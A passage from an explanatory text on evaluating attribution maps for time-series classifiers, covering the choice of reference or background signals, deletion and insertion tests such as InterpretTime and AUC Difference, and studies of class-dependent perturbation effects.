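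Reference recordings whose scores average 0.5 suit the question of why the model chose one class over the other. An engineer who wants to know how a recording differs from those of a healthy machine should use healthy recordings as the reference, even if they all score close to zero for the fault. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the effect of this choice with a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations. Changing the reference state changed the map, although the network and the attribution method stayed the same. Neither map was wrong, because "only the question differs". The study also warns that a variable may look important just because its value is far from the reference.

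*OperatorSHAP* (2026), a method for neural networks that process physical fields such as heat, recommends reporting the baseline with every map, because maps from different baselines may be uncorrelated. In two of its tests, replacing a zero baseline with each sample's mean barely changed the faithfulness scores when each baseline was judged against its own reference. Users therefore cannot tell from a good score which baseline fits their question.

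A user can repeat the explanation with several sets of background signals and compare the maps. Kim and Park did this for *GroupSegment-SHAP*, using ten background sets for one signal from each of four datasets. Their method's maps stayed similar, while those from KernelSHAP on individual values varied most. Repeating the explanation with different draws from the same training data tests only for random variation, so the user can also try a different kind of background. If the main conclusion changes, the user has to decide which background matches the question and state that choice next to the map.

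### Deletion and insertion tests

InterpretTime and AUC Difference check a map another way, by changing the parts it ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. AUC Difference combines a deletion test, which replaces samples in order of attribution, with an insertion test, which starts with the replacement signal and restores the original samples in the same order. Each test produces a curve of the output at each step, and the score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

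For the bearing recording, the coalition values supply both curves. With the order A, B, C, the output during deletion goes from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and during insertion from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Order | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (exact ranking) | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| B, A, C | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
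| C, B, A | 0.267 | 0.533 | −0.267 |

The exact ranking scores best here, but the score depends only on the order of the attributions. Values of 0.79, 0.01 and 0 would score as well as the exact values of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.033.

The test result also depends on the replacement values. If they match the background used for the attributions, the test cannot show that the background was a poor choice. If they differ from it, a low score may only reflect that difference.

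Papadeas and colleagues found three cases in which InterpretTime and AUC Difference substantially disagreed:

| Classifier and data | InterpretTime | AUC Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket, GunPoint | Zero background better | Average background better |
| MiniRocket, MilitaryPress | Zero better when replacing samples with default noise or the overall average; average better with global Gaussian noise or local averages | Average background better |
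| ResNet, Kepler | Backgrounds about equal with noise; zero better with the overall average; average better with local averages | Similar scores for most segmentations |

In the GunPoint case with the average background, accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as InterpretTime replaced more of the signal, although removing more evidence should have kept lowering it. The low score may therefore reflect a failure of the test as well as of the explanation. The original InterpretTime adds noise during training so that models can cope with replaced samples. Papadeas and colleagues omitted this step because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than deep networks, and they suspect that the omission made the results less consistent.

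Replacement values can also resemble one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on two networks and four datasets. They compared replacing the highest-ranked samples first with replacing the lowest-ranked first. On one two-class dataset, the order often mattered for signals from one class but hardly at all for the other. The network probably associated the replacement values with the other class, so replacing samples in its signals only confirmed the prediction. Averaging over both classes would hide this difference, so they recommend scoring each class separately and using several kinds of replacement.

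*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) followed this with tests on artificial signals. Each signal had 150 time steps and one pattern hidden in noise, and the pattern was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. Attributions for the class with the stronger or longer pattern scored better on overlap with the pattern's true position in seven of eight datasets. On the deletion-based test, the other class scored better in six of the eight. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

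Neither measure is perfect. A network may recognise a raised stretch of signal from its edges alone, and an accurate explanation would then miss most of the stretch. The experiment also covered three attribution methods, none based on Shapley values. A deletion test can still show that a map does no better than a random order, but a high score does not prove that the map highlights the right part of the signal.
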